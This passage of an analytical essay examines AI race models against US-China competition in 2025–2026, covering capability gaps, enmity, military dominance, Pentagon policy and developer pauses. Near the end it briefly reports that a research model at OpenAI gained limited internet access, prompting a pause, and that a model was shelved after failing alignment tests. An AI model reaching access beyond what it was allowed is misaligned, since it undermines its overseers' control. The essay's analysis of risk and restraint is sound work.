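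Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. All four seem to fit, but a single case for each combination can't separate the effect of information from everything else that differed. The classification is also open to question. They treat South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race, although the country was decades behind the superpowers. They also call its weapons thermonuclear, when it had only simpler fission bombs. They classify the missile race as a large gap with a capable leader, but the large Soviet lead did not exist.

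The Manhattan Project and the missile build-up both continued after the fears that prompted them had proved false, so correcting a mistake about a rival isn't always enough to stop a race. Historians would need to compare these programmes with similar ones that began without such fears to find out how much faster or more dangerous the fears made them, and no such comparison is available for the first atomic bomb.

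The absence of a global catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the atmosphere had caught fire in 1945, nobody would have survived to record it.

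## The United States and China in 2025 and 2026: do the models' assumptions hold?

The capability gap is the easiest input of a race model to measure today, because anyone can download many of China's best AI models and test them. In 1960, American officials could only estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Observers can also count the competitors, once they decide who is serious enough to include. They can only infer enmity and decisiveness from what governments and companies do. Estimating what winning would bring means judging technology that doesn't exist yet, and experts disagree sharply about it.

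### How far behind is China?

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so outsiders can run the models themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models like these take to match the scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

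That figure depends on the date, because the gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had already put the model online on 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

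The gap is wider in cyberattack skills, which matter more to armed forces. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests these skills regularly, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry reports a similar lag for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

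| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Developers' own claims can hide this difference. In July 2026, Moonshot claimed that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best American ones (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). British and American government testers then gave K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for cyber skills, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of their tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary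 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

These figures cover only models the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller, depending on which country's developers hold back more.

### What a three-month lead is worth in a race model

In the Armstrong model, a capability gap of 1 equals the boost a team gets from dropping all its precautions. Race models don't measure capability in days, so to use a three-month lead in the model, one would also need to know how long those precautions delay a team.

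When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For a three-month lead, this gives:

| Time saved by dropping all precautions | Leader's safety level, enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety level, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The same lead is therefore enough for complete safety or for very little, and the published measurements of the gap can't settle which.

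The race models also assume that the laggard develops its own capability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American AI models. If so, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese rivals, and gains less of a lead than the race models predict. A rival that depends on copying would also find it hard to take first place. The committee recommends deterring illicit extraction. If that worked, the gap between American and Chinese AI would show how much Chinese developers could do without it.

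### How many serious competitors are there?

The race has two competitors if one counts states, but the number of competing companies depends on how close to the leader a company must be to count. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58 points, on the index that Willison cites. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Two companies were therefore within three points of the top, and at least four were within five. The cut-off matters because a disaster is much more likely in Gan's model with four labs than with two.

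The list could be much longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. But the survey counted projects that aim to build AGI, and few readers of the index above would expect most of them to win.

The race models leave out the users of open-weight AI systems. Anyone with enough computing power can run a system that is a few months behind the best. These users aren't competing to be first, but they could still cause an accident. They add no risk in a race model where only the winner can cause a disaster, but if any operator of a powerful system can cause one, the number of racers understates the danger.

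### Enmity, and whether China is racing

Evidence on enmity is thin and mixed. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he sees a huge difference between first and second place. Yet his administration has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. A government that considered a Chinese victory almost as bad as disaster would be unlikely to allow the sale of chips that could help China win.

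The House Homeland Security Committee is more hostile, but the main comparison in its foreword is with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. American networks bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. That harm is serious but very small compared with human extinction.

Enmity can be high even without much hostility, because it also depends on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be. A government that values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and the worst AI accident at 10 has an enmity of 0.89. To estimate enmity, an observer would therefore need to know more than officials' opinions of China, and officials rarely say how bad they think losing control of AI would be.

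It is also unclear whether China is racing in the sense the race models require. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful AI models while voicing concern about the risks. But a country can build better AI models without trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign that China has that aim, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States.

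*Against racing to AGI* adds that in a real race governments would invest far more, researchers wouldn't move freely between countries, and companies wouldn't publish their weights. On the public evidence, a model with two equally determined states probably fits the United States better than it fits China. China could still have a secret programme, since the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years.

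### Does a small lead win?

Decisiveness is hard to observe because nobody has won yet. The nearest substitute is how often the leading developer changes, but leading an index for a month differs from winning a military contest.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that, historically, adopting a new military technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, a lead of a few months in developing it should have only a modest effect on who ends up ahead militarily. A country that develops the technology later could still win by training and reorganising its forces faster.

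### The case that a lead could bring dominance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. AI could provide one, the argument goes, because once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, each generation speeds up the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a 93-day lead would be worth about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

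That lead would then have to become military power. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate this step in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, Karl Mueller writes that advocates expect AGI to provide attacks that no rival can resist, defences that stop even a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics.

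Cyberattack may be the most plausible route, because software needs no factories. In testimony that draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, Mitre asked senators to imagine a company that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. He said a country that controlled such a company might be able to launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left its enemy unable to retaliate in kind, though he did not predict that this would happen.

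*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and other works extend the worry to nuclear weapons. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence reliable. Even a state that could disarm its rival for only a week might impose terms that lasted much longer.

This dispute matters because a smaller prize makes restraint easier, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

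### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks this is very unlikely. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon argues that even a richer or technically superior rival faces this danger unless it can destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

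Destroying a rival's nuclear forces would require thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each one, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives. The attacker also couldn't be sure its estimate was right, and the defender could add decoys or new hiding places.

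Defence is harder still, because an attacker can overwhelm missile defences with decoys and with weapons that change course at random. It could also avoid missiles entirely, for instance by smuggling small bombs into the country in advance. Fearon expects states to guard against hacking by cutting their nuclear command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks.

The argument is vulnerable because the probabilities in the submarine example multiply only if finding each submarine is a separate problem. A single breakthrough, such as a sensor that could detect submarines throughout the oceans, could expose all ten at once. Fearon replies that the defender would respond with countermeasures, but he accepts that time would matter. New submarines and launchers take years to build, but in the fast scenario the leader's advantage might appear within months.

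*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also objects that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. That is fair, but it doesn't give a reason to think the threat is likely. Given what is now known about physics and engineering, Fearon has the stronger argument about nuclear arsenals. He is less reassuring about smaller conflicts. He thinks AI could help a state seize or hold territory that its rival wouldn't risk nuclear war to defend, and he discusses how better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan.

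### Slow adoption

Armed forces also have to put AI to use. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, and the forces that receive the weapon must then make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The Pentagon's record supports this. In January 2026, the Department of War gave its branches 30 days to hand over data catalogues that a May 2021 memorandum had already required. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a shrinking workforce and too much emphasis on research could slow adoption further.

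Software can spread much faster. According to The Decoder, the department's generative AI platform had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, half of the three million people it is intended for. Much of this use is routine office work, but some involves military planning and combat operations.

Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the claim that new drones or missiles could bring sudden dominance. It is a weaker objection to the cyber strike scenario that Mitre described, because a small team could launch such a strike without retraining an army.

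### Fast imitation

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether any state could stay far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A state with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15, but that doesn't mean it would dominate one with level 29. A state would need a lead of many levels, and its rivals have several ways to stop it from getting one.

Rivals could steal the model. Observers generally place AI companies' security at the second or third of five levels, where the fifth can withstand the best-resourced states. Rivals could also train their own systems on a model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is one form of the capability extraction that the House committee complains about. Mueller thinks China might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first and then try to put the technology to better use.

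If theft and copying failed, a desperate rival could turn to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a deterrence regime based on this threat, in which no state tries to build superintelligence because others would disable the project. The paper therefore treats AI as a possible source of dominance and also gives a reason why rivals might stop any state from achieving it. *Against racing to AGI* considers such a regime worth studying but doubts that it would last, since better algorithms would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. The regime could also lead to war if one side attacked by mistake.

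The measured gaps support the argument about imitation. Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the public frontier, and AISI's figures show them getting closer in cyber skills. But they have been following models that anyone can buy access to. A system that a government kept secret and well guarded would be harder to copy, though we can't tell from the public record how much harder.

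The main reply is that a rapid burst of AI-driven research could leave imitators behind before they could copy anything. *Against racing to AGI* answers that such a burst would also make loss of control more likely, and then no state would hold the advantage. This lowers the expected value of racing but offers little comfort, because it replaces the risk of a rival's victory with the risk of a shared disaster.

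At the present pace of progress, a lead of three to seven months looks too short and too easy to copy to make either country dominant. If AI made research ten times faster, a lead of that length could be enough.

### What officials have said about speed and risk

Governments' beliefs about dominance can lead them to accept more risk, even if those beliefs are wrong. The clearest official statement on the trade-off between speed and safety is still the Department of War's memo of 9 January 2026, which ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, justified this ranking by saying that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future".

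Hegseth didn't define imperfect alignment. An AI safety researcher might take it to include a system that escapes human control. But in the memo he also objected to ideological "tuning" and to suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, so he may have meant models that refuse instructions. The public text doesn't mention AGI or loss of control, and it doesn't name an adversary.

The memo does change how the department handles risk. It lists testing and certification policies among the "blockers" to remove when they hold up rapid fielding. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in law, and officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". The leading projects must report their deployment speed every month, but the memo sets no matching measure for accidents. According to The Decoder, the Navy's AI strategy has since also ranked speed above alignment.

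Hegseth gave the race as his reason for accepting more risk, which is close to direct evidence that belief in a race raises accepted risk. It is weaker evidence that the belief caused the policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. A department that dislikes slow procedures would have wanted to remove them even without a race.

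Companies have similarly mixed motives. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of OpenAI, which argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would harm American prospects against China. Such rules would also have been costly for OpenAI whatever China did.

The contributors to the RAND collection disagree about what would calm the competition. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because rivalry is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. They are concerned with different disasters, since Kreps is writing mainly about wars that start from miscalculation.

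Most race models omit the risk that a state that believes it is about to lose for good will attack its rival's data centres, even if the feared breakthrough was never going to happen. Mueller is concerned about this risk and therefore advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do, but notes that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because it attracts investment.

### Delays in the middle of the race

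Some developers have slowed down despite the competition. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and acknowledged that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

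These decisions are the kind of restraint that *Against racing to AGI* considers essential. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which achieve little if a developer has too much to lose by stopping when the results are bad.

The timing doesn't fit the simplest race models, which predict that close rivals will cut safety when capabilities are public. OpenAI held back when Anthropic and Google were about level with it or ahead, and a few months after Kimi K3 had brought China nearer the frontier. One explanation is that the incident made disaster seem more likely or more damaging. Another is that an unreliable model would have hurt OpenAI's own customers and reputation, so the company had reason to delay regardless of what its rivals did. Political pressure may also have contributed, since the White House Accord followed within days. One company's decisions aren't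 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The pause was also short. Eleven days is about an eighth of the 93-day gap between the best American and Chinese public models, so OpenAI could pause that long without risking the American lead. Shelving a model for a month or more put its developer at a greater disadvantage, though mostly against other American companies. Neither decision shows what OpenAI or the US government would do if a pause meant falling behind China.

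Commercial delays can also affect the armed forces. The Department of War's 30-day deadline for adopting a new model doesn't start until a company releases one. As long as the Pentagon relies on commercial models, developers' standards will partly determine how much risk the Pentagon takes.
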